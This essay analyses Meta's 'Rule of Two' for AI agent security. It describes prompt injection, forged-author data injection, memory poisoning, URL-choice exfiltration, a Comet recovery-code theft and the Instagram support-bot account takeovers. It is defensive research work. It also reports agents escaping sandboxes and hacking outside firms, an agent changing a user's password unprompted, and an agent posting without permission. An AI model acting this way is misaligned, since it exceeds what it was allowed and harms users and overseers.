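Under their boundary, Meta's coding agent could hardly read the company's own code. Meta presumably intends a looser one, in which code is trusted if employees wrote it and the company controls who can change it. That is defensible, but it leaves the problem of outside packages, which nearly all modern software depends on, because an employee who adds a package has not read most of its code.

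Tool descriptions enter the context window before the agent acts. *SPA* (2026), a study of agent security, treats tools' names, descriptions and input formats as a separate entry point for attackers. The same applies to skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the descriptions of all installed skills enter the standing instructions before the user asks for anything, even if the agent never uses them. It also cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822, about one in eight, refer to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A developer may inspect such a skill and correctly approve it, but still be exposed later if someone changes the page it refers to.

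### Everyone who could have edited the text

The name on a document identifies at most one of the people who wrote it. A finance director might create a list of suppliers and let forty colleagues and an outside accountant edit it. The file would still show the director as its owner, but any of the other 41 people could have added the line the agent is reading. The list should therefore be trusted only as much as the least trustworthy person who can edit it.

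Untrusted text can also get through when someone copies it into a trusted source. If a support worker pastes a customer's complaint into an internal ticket, a filter that checks only who opened the ticket will admit the customer's words along with the employee's. An agent's own notes can also contain an outsider's text, if the agent summarised a web page in an earlier session and saved the summary in its memory.

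Meta does not define "author-lineage", but "lineage" suggests a check on a text's whole history. A safe version would admit a text only if the developer trusts everyone who could have written or altered any part of it, and everyone whose material went into it. This is much stricter than checking the sender. For example, the [BC] Email-Bot reads mail only from close friends, but it would still have to reject or trim a message in which a friend forwards a stranger's newsletter. Meta's example does not mention forwarded mail.

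The evidence of authorship also has to be hard to fake. *ROPE* (2026), a proposed defense against prompt injection, lets an agent use a value in a consequential action only if the value has "unforgeable provenance" and comes from the user or from someone the user explicitly designated. The display name on an email fails this test because the sender can type anything there. A platform's record of which account posted a comment is much better evidence, as long as the owner is the one using the account.

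A trusted person can also vouch for someone else's text, so GitHub's filter takes merging into account. However, a maintainer who merges a stranger's code has usually checked whether it works, and may not have read each comment with an AI agent in mind.

### When a trusted sender's account is stolen

Nine days after Meta published the rule, Rebholz (2025) objected to the [BC] version of Email-Bot in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, a post for the security company Evoke. He questioned the assumption that email from trustworthy senders is always legitimate, since attackers regularly take over real accounts and send phishing messages to the owners' contacts.

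A long list of trusted senders makes this more likely. If a user trusts 200 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. These figures are illustrative, and most thieves won't be looking for AI agents to hijack. But a hijacked Email-Bot can send mail from its owner's account, and the owner is presumably on other people's trusted lists. If those people use similar bots, one stolen account could lead to many more.

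Meta's advice to layer protections partly addresses the objection. Least privilege would limit what a hijacked bot could reach, for instance to recent messages instead of the whole inbox, and a filter such as Prompt Guard might recognise the malicious email. But Meta doesn't specify which extra layers a [BC] agent needs. Human approval is the obvious candidate, but developers choose [BC] largely to avoid it.

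Extra layers also help less if they share an assumption. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that uses written rules to check outside text for injections. One rule for agents with tools treats content as benign if it comes from the source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, the monitor does not count instructions in that email as an injection. Without this rule, the agent could never do what Alice asks. But if someone has stolen Alice's account, a sender filter and this monitor will both pass the attacker's message, because both rely on who sent it.

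The objection is stronger against Email-Bot than against the internal coder, because nobody can impose a company's security measures on a user's friends. A company can require its engineers to log in with hardware security keys, and it can watch for suspicious logins and shut down a stolen account within minutes.

### False data without an instruction

In the attacks described so far, the malicious text tells the agent to do something. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need to include an instruction. The attacker can instead give the agent false facts, disguised as facts from a reliable source, while it continues with the user's own task.

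An email tool, for example, returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender and the body, with punctuation marking where each field starts and stops. The mail service fills in the sender, but the attacker writes the body and can make part of it look like the start of another record, with Alice as the sender. Ordinary software follows the format exactly, so it parses the record as one email from a stranger. A language model infers the structure from how the text looks, so it may treat the fake record as a second email, from Alice, even if the punctuation is wrong.

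Choi and colleagues tested this on an agent running GPT-5.2 in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time without added defenses, while false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. A model's training against injected instructions is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle false data.

Meta's recommended filters also offer little help. Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 false-data attacks. AlignmentCheck, a part of Meta's LlamaFirewall that checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the correct reason for only one. This is understandable because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. The only defense that stopped every attack was a strict version of CaMeL that tracks where each piece of data came from.

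The attack matters for author filtering because it can forge the author. In another test, a user asked a coding agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had recommended on GitHub. An outsider had posted a comment that contained a fake maintainer comment, which presented a harmful command as the fix. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. If a developer only instructs an agent to trust maintainers, the model has to work out who the maintainers are from text that outsiders can write.

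A filter outside the model should withstand this forgery. GitHub's gateway, for instance, filters comments by the account that posted them, so if it excludes outsiders, it removes an outsider's whole comment, including the forged text.

An attacker doesn't always need to disguise false data. *SPA* points out that an agent can follow the steps the user intended and still send a payment to a bank account that the attacker chose. An attacker who can edit a supplier's record only has to change the account number. A developer who thinks of property A as text that might contain instructions could let a table of names and numbers through unchecked. Meta's phrase "untrustworthy inputs" is broader, and developers of [BC] agents need to apply it in that broader sense.

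### The Instagram support assistant

In most of these examples, the user is honest and the danger comes from text someone else wrote. But in spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts just by chatting with Meta's own AI support assistant.

Meta (2026) announced the assistant's worldwide launch in March. The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings, at first only on Facebook, and Meta had begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that attackers had asked the assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the victim's home town. The attacker then asked the assistant to add a new email address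 to the victim's account, received a code at that address, and used the code to reset the password. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code meant the system did not properly check whether the requester's email address matched the one on the account. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to repair the check before a relaunch.

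Meta reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach occurred on 17 April and affected 20,225 people, and that it discovered the problem on 31 May. That total may be too high, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. Meta called its Nebraska count an upper bound for this reason, and it probably counted the same way elsewhere. Reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cited researchers who thought that it had not. But Meta's letter indicates that it blocked the final login, and Krebs on Security reports that the attackers found the same.

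Meta's letter does not apply the Rule of Two to the assistant, but the company's public descriptions contain enough for an outside analysis:

- **Property A: yes.** Anyone locked out of an account could start a chat, and so could anyone pretending to be. A coding agent can usually treat its user's request as trusted, but here the user's identity was the very thing in doubt.
- **Property B: yes.** Account recovery is a sensitive system, because whoever controls it can get into the account. Meta's *Customer support* page also advertises help tailored to the user's account, device and recent activity.
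- **Property C: yes.** The assistant could trigger password resets and send messages to an email address that the person in the chat had supplied.

On this analysis, the assistant had all three properties, so Meta's rule required human approval or other reliable validation. A working check on the email address could have met that requirement, but the check failed, so the assistant was in effect running without supervision.

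The case is weaker evidence about prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly counted as prompt injection, and drew the simpler lesson that nobody should let a support bot hand over an account in a single step. The attackers did not have to override the assistant's instructions, since they asked for a service it was meant to provide. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have been just as easy to abuse. If Meta's engineers had classified the assistant under the rule, they would have learned that security depended entirely on the check, but not that the check was broken.

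A [BC] design could not have solved the problem, because the assistant serves only people who can't yet prove who they are. Meta's promised fix restricts property C instead. If the recovery system sends reset links only to an address already on the account, the link will go to the owner no matter how persuasively a stranger asks for it.

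## Keeping private data and sensitive systems away from the agent

An [AC] agent may read any text and act without anyone's approval, because nothing within its reach would be of much use to an attacker. Its developer expects malicious text to take over the model occasionally. The attacker can then make the agent send requests anywhere, but the agent has nothing valuable to put in them.

This design is easier to get right than [BC] in one respect. The developer of a [BC] agent has to make sure that every document the agent reads is trustworthy, whereas an [AC] developer has to check the files, accounts and network connections the agent can reach, which are usually fewer and change less often. The drawback is that an [AC] agent can't help with anything that depends on the user's own data.

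### Meta's research assistant

Meta's example is a hypothetical Web Browsing Research Assistant that fills in forms, sends large numbers of requests to arbitrary web addresses, and reads the results to revise its plan. Filtering its input by author would make little sense because its job is to find pages written by strangers, and a person could hardly approve every request.

Meta restricts property B instead. The browser runs in a restrictive sandbox and starts without preloaded session data, which would include the files that keep a person logged in to websites. The assistant gets little private information beyond the user's initial prompt, and the user sees a notice about how their data might be shared.

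Suppose a user asks the assistant to compare dehumidifiers for a damp basement, and one of the pages it opens contains an instruction to find the user's home address in their email and submit it through a form. The assistant may well try, but when it opens the email site, it reaches a login page and has no password to enter. The sandbox contains none of the user's files either. The attacker can still make the assistant send out the user's prompt, but that reveals only that someone has a damp basement and is looking for a dehumidifier.

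Other prompts would be more useful to an attacker. Someone who asks about treatments for a rare illness, and names their employer to find out what its insurance covers, has put private data into the context window before the assistant opens any web page. The security company Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents and demonstrated how such data can leak. In its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious document gets the agent to copy text from the chat into a web address and open it, which doesn't require access to any account. So, strictly speaking, the research assistant has property B to a small degree. Meta presumably accepts this because the user decides what to type.

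The notice is the weakest of Meta's controls, since it blocks nothing and helps only if the user reads it and then leaves private data out. The browser company Brave chose not to have its agent ask permission for each site, because repeated, uninformative warnings teach people to ignore warnings. Having someone check the prompt itself may work better. In a blog post about coding agents, Duffield points out that a bug report may contain private data, which the person passing it to a research agent can remove first.

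Microsoft announced a product of this kind the day before Meta published its rule. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025), a post on the company's blog, describes a research agent that works on a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer in Microsoft's cloud. The machine has no connection to the customer's internal network or the user's device, and it keeps no credentials. Access to the user's work data is off by default.

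But the user can change that default, or take control of the machine and log in to a website. Either choice can give the agent property B while it continues to read the open web. Customers have good reasons to want this access. One commented under the announcement that his employer's policy prevented him from logging in through the virtual machine, and asked whether the agent could assume his account instead.

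### What counts as sensitive

Meta gives examples of sensitive data and systems but no test for recognising them. A workable test is to ask what an attacker who controlled the agent could do with each thing it can reach. By this test, some things are sensitive even though they contain no secrets.

| What the developer keeps out of reach | What an attacker could do with it | How it can slip back in |
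|---|---|---|
| Private data | Read it and send it out | The user pastes it into the prompt |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Use them from any computer, even after the session ends | A programmer leaves a key in a settings file |
| Logged-in accounts | Read messages, spend money or write to people as the user | The agent loads a browser profile from an earlier session |
| Internal networks | Reach databases and devices that accept any request from inside the network | The sandbox runs on a company server |
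| Production systems | Alter or stop a service that people rely on | The test copy shares a database with the live service |

Private data can also reach the agent through a service that already has information about the user. In another of its tests, Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants without giving it an address. The search engine personalised the results, so the agent could infer the user's city from them and leak it.

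A sandbox is software running on a computer, often alongside other systems, so a flaw in it can expose an internal network. Developers may overlook this risk if they think of the sandbox as sealed. Meta fixed one such flaw just before it launched its agent Muse. According to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, the flaw could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases.

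Even careful isolation can fail if the sandbox shares infrastructure with outside systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation during internal tests, and they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outdated software adds to the risk. Trail of Bits found that many browsers with built-in agents run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so an attacker who hijacks the model might also take over the browser.

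### One login or one key is enough

When a person logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a small file called a session cookie. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the account's owner. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the cookie opens the account without the password or the second proof of identity. An agent therefore has property B if it uses a browser in which somebody has logged in, even if it doesn't know any passwords.

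The browsers that Trail of Bits tested automatically reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests, so a malicious page could send the agent to any site where the user was logged in to retrieve private data. Willison described a similar flaw that Brave's researchers found in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion, a malicious post there got it to find the user's email address, start an account recovery and fetch the resulting code from a logged-in Gmail page. Perplexity's attempts to fix the problem failed.

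Giving an agent access to a mailbox is especially risky because many other accounts send their recovery codes there. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* describes Meta's internal tests of an agent codenamed Hatch, which reportedly got into an employee's Gmail and then changed the password of their account on a health-tracking site, apparently with no attacker involved.

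Giving the agent its own browser only partly keeps private data away from it. ChatGPT's cloud browser can't access the user's open tabs or saved passwords, but Notebookcheck reports that it keeps its own cookies and logins. If the user logs in to a bank there once, the agent may still have access to the bank the next time it reads an untrusted web page. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) explains that customers can stay logged in between sessions by saving a browser profile, which cuts setup time from minutes to tens of seconds. Starting a new session empties the context window but does not delete cookies, so the developer has to clear those too.

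Access keys cause the same problem in agents that don't use a browser. Suppose a developer puts a key in a research agent's sandbox so that the agent can save its reports to the company's cloud storage. If the key gives access to everything in that storage, the agent has all three properties. An attacker might also get the agent to send out the key, and could then access the storage without the agent. A key that can only add files to one empty folder would still let the agent save its reports, with far less risk.

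The simplest way to keep private data away from a browser agent is to browse logged out. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI retired in August 2026, had a mode in which the agent used no existing cookies and, according to OpenAI, could not be logged in to the user's accounts without specific approval. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for any task that didn't require an account. Willison called the mode "very smart" but objected that the logged-in alternative left security decisions to ordinary users. Trail of Bits also recommends isolated browsing, but acknowledges that it removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these browsers. Users can log in again when a task needs it, but doing so is inconvenient and gives the agent property B from then on.

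### The dispute over the "safe" label

Willison objected to the word "safe" in Meta's original diagram because an [AC] agent may do harm without accessing anything private. The diagram used "Danger" only for the center, where all three properties overlap.

A commenter called ArcHound disliked the label for a more practical reason in the Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. ArcHound worried that managers would treat a diagram marked "safe" as permission to drop other security practices, and half-jokingly suggested relabeling the pairs "danger" and the center "OMG stop". The concern has some merit because Willison, who defended the rule in the same thread, said it improved on earlier work only by helping people understand the problem. If that is the rule's main use, a misleading word in the diagram is a serious defect.

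Mick Ayzenberg, who identified himself as one of the post's authors, called the complaints about the label "100% valid", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". In another reply to Willison, he said that property B includes any sensitive system, private or not.

Meta's text had said "sensitive systems or private data" from the start, so this was not a new definition. Willison swapped the adjectives in his objection, writing "private systems or sensitive data". The misreading is understandable, because the diagram's list of examples for property B ends with "other sensitive data". Someone who learned the rule from the diagram would think mainly of things an attacker might want to read.

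Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection as far as the user is concerned, but only by making [AC] lower-risk by definition. The pair can still be useful, because the definition can remind developers to consider what the agent could damage as well as what it could reveal.

### Spam, public posts and other people's systems

Ayzenberg defines an agent's sensitive systems as those that matter to critical security outcomes "for its user", but a hijacked agent can also harm people who have never used it.

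A malicious page could contain instructions for Meta's research assistant to post advertisements through every comment form it can find. The assistant can fill in forms and send many requests. If a company runs 50,000 research sessions a day, malicious pages hijack 0.1% of them and each hijacked agent submits 2,000 forms, strangers receive 100,000 pieces of spam a day. The users lose nothing except perhaps their research. The assistant is still [AC] on Ayzenberg's definition, and Meta lists the proliferation of spam among the dangers that its rule does not address. This position is consistent, but "lower risk" then means lower risk for the user. The company running the assistant might also be harmed if other websites begin to block its addresses.

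Public posting is harder to classify, because the harm depends on who believes the post. The user's own account is sensitive because a post from it can damage their reputation, while a post from a new, anonymous account usually matters less. In March 2026, an agent contributed to a data exposure at Meta just by posting bad advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee had asked the agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and that the agent posted an answer without permission. Following the answer exposed data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. No attacker was involved, but one who could make an agent post there might have achieved the same result. A forum where engineers act on what they read is therefore probably a sensitive system, even if every message on it is routine.

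An agent may also be able to break into systems that nobody gave it access to. Meta said in August 2026 that one of its models had done this to an outside company during a security test. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular had misconfigured the test environment and accidentally connected the model to the internet. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Straits Times) cites a report that the model also altered the hacked company's internal environment.

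Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem a week earlier. Three of its models had entered the production systems of three organisations, mostly by basic means such as weak passwords and SQL injection. Their instructions had described the targets as simulated, and the models acted on that basis.

These incidents involved no prompt injection, and the testers had asked the models to find and exploit weaknesses. They don't show how often a malicious web page could persuade a research agent to do the same, and many models would probably refuse. But they weaken Meta's assurance that hijacking an [AC] Email-Bot in a test environment has "no meaningful impact". That assurance depends on the agent being unable to get out of the environment, and in these cases somebody had misconfigured the setting meant to prevent it. A developer who lists what an agent can reach should therefore include any system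 on the same network with a weak password, because a capable model may be able to break in without being given the password.

Isolating the agent from the user's data does little to protect other people, who need some limit on what the agent sends. Microsoft's research agent runs in a virtual machine, and a classifier also checks whether each network request from the sandbox has a safe destination and is relevant to the user's task. The agent asks for confirmation before it takes actions. The classifier will sometimes be wrong, but a request to post advertisements on hundreds of unrelated websites should be among the easier ones to catch.

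## Limiting what the agent can change or send

An [AB] agent depends on a limit on outgoing requests, which is only an extra precaution for an [AC] agent. An attacker may control the model in an [AB] agent, such as the Email-Bot, while private data is in the context window, so the harness has to block any request that would send the data out or do damage.

Many useful assistants fit this pair because they mostly read and summarise. But some tools that appear only to fetch data also send it.

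### Meta's travel assistant

Meta's hypothetical travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal details, so Meta restricts property C in two ways. A person has to confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. The assistant may also open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed itself.

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lisbon, and the assistant reads a review containing an instruction to book the most expensive suite and send the user's passport number to the reviewer's website. The booking stops at the confirmation screen, where the user sees the price. To send the passport number, the assistant would have to request a web address that contains it. The harness refuses that request without asking the user, because no trusted source has returned that address.

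Michael Bargury, a security researcher who annotated Meta's post, liked that this approach differs from removing one part of Willison's trifecta. The assistant keeps its web tool, and the harness limits what the assistant can put into it. This keeps the assistant more useful but gives weaker protection than removing the tool, because a restricted tool can still leak whatever its developer failed to anticipate.

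### How reading can send data

The image trick works because servers commonly log the addresses they receive, so opening an ordinary web page carries the same risk. If the page's address ends in "colour=blue", the server's owner can find "blue" in the log. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), this can also happen in the background when an agent previews a link, so the user may never notice.

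*Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks on an agent that automatically previews links. The attacks got the agent to make an unintended network request about 89% of the time, while its visible reply looked harmless. Safety checks that examined only the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks, so developers have to control the agent's network requests directly.

OpenAI lets an agent open a web address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of public web pages. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations compiles the index, so a listed address existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't listed, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considers a list of reputable sites insufficient because many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and because a strict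 list produces too many warnings. Google's Chrome browser also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, as *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains.

Anthropic's control resembles Meta's more closely. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a page for developers, states that Claude can't construct web addresses. At first, Claude could open only addresses supplied by the user or returned by an earlier search or fetched page. In July, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul got around this rule by building a site where the agent's choice of links conveyed information. Every request passed the check because each address had appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

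An agent can leak data without writing any of it into an address, because its choice of address can carry information. Choosing among n addresses can convey up to log₂ n bits, and k choices can convey up to k × log₂ n. With 32 links on each page, every request can carry up to five bits, roughly one letter. Anthropic's tool lets developers limit the number of requests, and a limit of ten would cap this leak at 50 bits. Even one bit may be too much if it reveals whether the user is pregnant. OpenAI's check could in principle allow the same kind of leak, since the agent's choice of a public address may depend on a secret even if the address doesn't contain it.

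Meta's wording would have ruled out Paul's links, because a stranger's website isn't a trusted source. But Meta doesn't say whether a search engine is one. Search engines return addresses that strangers have registered, so a developer who trusts the results still lets strangers influence which addresses the agent can choose from.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, avoids the problem by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages. According to OpenAI, browsing then sends no live requests outside the company's own network, so an attacker's server receives nothing. Willison (2026) reported the setting's release to personal accounts in June and approved of the design. Lockdown Mode comes close to an [AB] agent, but it considerably limits what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says that search results may be out of date or missing, and that the setting disables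 agent mode and deep research. Connected apps, which company administrators can leave on, still pose some risk.

### Which tools have property C

*ROPE*, the defense that checks where a value came from before the agent uses it, divides tools into two classes. State-changing tools change something outside the agent's context or send data out of it. All other tools are read-only, and the harness lets them run unchecked. Separating sending from other changes is useful because a developer can't undo the leak of a secret the way they can restore a deleted file from a backup.

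- **Read-only tools** fetch information without revealing anything to an outsider or changing anything, as when an agent searches the user's own inbox.
- **State-changing tools** alter something, such as a file's name, without necessarily telling anyone.
- **Outward-sending tools** deliver data to someone else, for instance by email or through a web form.

A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. *ROPE* puts opening a web page, which seems read-only, among the tools that need a check, because the address may carry data. Editing a document changes state, and it also sends data if an outsider can open the document. A calendar tool changes class when the agent adds a guest. The developer therefore has to classify each use of a tool, taking into account what the agent puts into it and who can see the result.

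Tool suppliers can help by labelling what their tools do. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting tools to agents, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (dealing with outside parties). Agents should assume that an unlabelled tool is both destructive and open-world. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Meta hopes that tool calls will one day be labelled with the Rule of Two properties they involve, but those labels would have the same weakness unless something else enforced them.

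A safer default is to block every tool call that the developer hasn't explicitly allowed. Specialists from Amazon's cloud division AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call this the most critical pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

### Whether the agent's own memory counts

Bargury asked whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. He guessed Meta meant only actions that alter something outside the agent, but thought internal state would become crucial for agents that keep lasting notes. Meta's post doesn't settle the question.

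Adding to the context window can't reasonably count as changing state, because every agent does it at every step. Saved memory is different because it outlasts the session. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an attack on an agent without memory ends when the harness discards the context window. If the agent has memory, the attacker only has to get text into storage, where a later session may retrieve it.

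An attack that carries over between sessions through saved data can defeat the rule even if every session appears to comply. For example, an [AB] agent reads a malicious web page and saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. A week later, a [BC] agent that otherwise reads only trusted documents loads the note and pays the attacker. The attack has used all three properties, although each developer counted only two.

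Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants. In 60 days of links sent by email, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct examples from 31 legitimate companies. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and success varied between assistants and over time.

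The safest answer to Bargury is to treat saving a note to memory as a change of state whenever the session has included untrusted text. The user would then have to confirm each note or do without it. Alternatively, the agent could save notes freely, but every later session that loads them would have property A, so a [BC] agent couldn't use them.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also recommends restricting what the agent may write to memory and recording where each entry came from. A filter on incoming text is likely to miss a planted memory that looks like an ordinary fact. Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so it doesn't block this kind of attack.

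### What each control stops and costs

Developers can restrict property C in several ways, and most products will need more than one of them.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients | Messages and payments to strangers | The agent can't deal with a new contact or supplier | An approved person receives a phishing message |
| Approved web addresses | Data written into an address | Some legitimate pages become unavailable | The choice of address conveys data |
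| Drafts instead of sent messages | Messages that nobody has seen | A person has to read every draft | The reader overlooks something |
| Spending limits | Losses above the limit | Large purchases need approval | The attacker stays below the limit |
| Reversible actions | Permanent damage to files and records | Storage, and delay before a deletion is final | Nobody notices in time to undo the action |

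Limiting an agent to approved recipients can block ordinary errands. In one of *ROPE*'s tests, a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only on the bill. The check refused the payment because an attacker's account number would have reached the agent in the same way. The user would have had to supply the number or approve the payment.

A draft protects the user only if displaying it sends nothing. If the preview loads an image from an address that the agent wrote, any data in that address leaves before the user presses "send". The harness should show drafts as plain text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a related control in ChatGPT, which looks for outgoing requests that contain information from the conversation and either blocks them or shows the user exactly what they would transmit.

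Spending limits are useful because a check on a value's origin can't handle an amount the agent calculated. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The company expects some customers to fool the worker, so the company's software limits how much each customer can get. An agent's spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. If an agent can spend $50 at a time with no daily limit, an attacker can take $5,000 in 100 payments. With a daily limit of $200 and a user who checks the account once a week, the loss before the next check is at most $1,400.

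Making changes reversible is the easiest control for files and records, where the harness can keep old versions. Help Net Security reports that the AWS and SANS specialists recommend storing backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them, since a hijacked agent could otherwise delete both the original and the backup. By default, *ROPE* blocks actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a code repository, unless the user's request names the target.

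### When an approved destination leaks

Researchers disagree about whether it's enough to check where data is going. *Environment Steering* (2026) recommends guarding only the destination, not the content. If the agent can send data only to the destination named in the user's request, an attacker receives nothing, whatever the message contains.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, argue that permission to contact a destination doesn't include permission to send it everything. They gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which involved uploading a status report to an approved service. Malicious text instructed the agent to include a secret. When a sandbox blocked the network, they saw no harm from the attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. When they then let a program outside the sandbox deliver any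 request addressed to the approved service, the service received the reports again, but it also received the secrets.

Checking the content helped, but how much depended on the rule used. Singh and Srinivasa tried blocking any message that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. Legitimate uploads still worked, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate test, the program accepted only a report that exactly matched a specification. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting, until the researchers made the check ignore such differences. They used one model and few tasks, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often.

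The two positions are compatible if "destination" means the people who can read what arrives. If a user asks the agent to write to Alice, and only Alice reads her mail, a destination check prevents theft by anyone else. The check fails if the approved destination is a public project page or a chat channel that includes outsiders, because the attacker can read the post. OpenAI similarly advises administrators who use Lockdown Mode not to allow changes, even for a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result.

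A web domain is an especially poor way to specify where an agent may send data, because approving a domain approves every function available there. InfoQ (2026) reports that a malicious file got Anthropic's Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The service's domain was on the approved list because the product needed it, and that approval also covered storage in other people's accounts. Anthropic now routes the traffic through a program that accepts only the credentials for the current session.

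Chrome's design limits where the agent can send data during each task. Parker describes two sets of sites, one that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type, so it can send data only to sites in the second set. The first version of this design tracked only the second set, and Google expected to adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction. If the second set includes a site with public comments, the agent can still publish private data there.

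Content can be unsafe even when its destination is completely private. In another of *ROPE*'s tests, a user asked an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the article caused the agent to send that colleague a phishing link too. Of the 51 attacks that got past the defense in the main tests, 21 went through an approved channel like this.

### The harm an [AB] agent can still do

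Another 23 of those 51 attacks needed no action, because the harm was in the agent's reply. The malicious text got the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which no check on tool calls could have prevented. Meta counts such misinformation as a lower-consequence outcome.

The travel assistant's reply, though, can mislead the user into confirming a bad booking. Suppose a planted review gets the assistant to describe a poor hotel as the best in Lisbon. The confirmation screen shows the correct name and price, and the user approves the booking based on what the assistant told them. The control has worked as Meta intended, but the user has still been misled. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance director signs a contract worth millions after a planted memory biases an assistant's comparison of suppliers.

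The reply can also leak data if it includes a link the agent composed. Even if the harness refuses to open the link, the user can click it and send the data themselves. The address check should therefore cover links in replies as well as the agent's own requests. A confirmation screen can reduce the risk from false descriptions if it takes the hotel's rating and cancellation terms directly from a booking system the developer trusts, so the user can compare them with the assistant's description.

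## Tracking the three properties during a session

Some tasks need different pairs of properties at different stages. An agent might research suppliers on the open web, for example, and then compare their prices with a company's confidential budget. Meta's rule allows such tasks because it limits only what an agent can combine within one session. A new session can have a different pair, because any malicious text disappears with the old context window.

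### Switching pairs within a session

Meta also allows some switches without a new session. In its example, an agent starts as [AC] and browses the internet, then makes a "one-way switch" that removes its ability to communicate and gives it access to internal systems. Meta leaves out the other safe switches for brevity, but advises developers to check whether an attack could still complete the chain from A to B to C.

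Meta doesn't explain the reasoning, but it follows from how a context window works. A malicious page or confidential budget stays in the context window even if the harness takes away the tool the agent used to read it. The agent therefore remains exposed to untrusted text and private data until the harness discards the context. But the harness can remove the agent's ability to act at any time. Once it withdraws the email tool, for example, the agent can't send email, whatever it has read.

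It follows that an agent that has already used both of its properties can safely switch only to [AB].

| Switch | Safe in the same session? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [AC] to [AB] | Yes, if the harness removes C before it grants B | A hijacked model can read private data but can't send or change anything |
| [BC] to [AB] | Yes, if the harness removes C before untrusted text arrives | A hijacked model can't send or change anything |
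| [AB] to [AC] | No | The private data is still in the context, and the agent could now send it out |
| [BC] to [AC] | No | The private data is still in the context |
| [AB] to [BC] | No | The untrusted text is still in the context |
| [AC] to [BC] | No | The untrusted text is still in the context |

Meta's example mentions only disabling communication, but property C also covers changing state. If the agent could still edit internal records after the switch, a malicious page it had read earlier could make it delete them.

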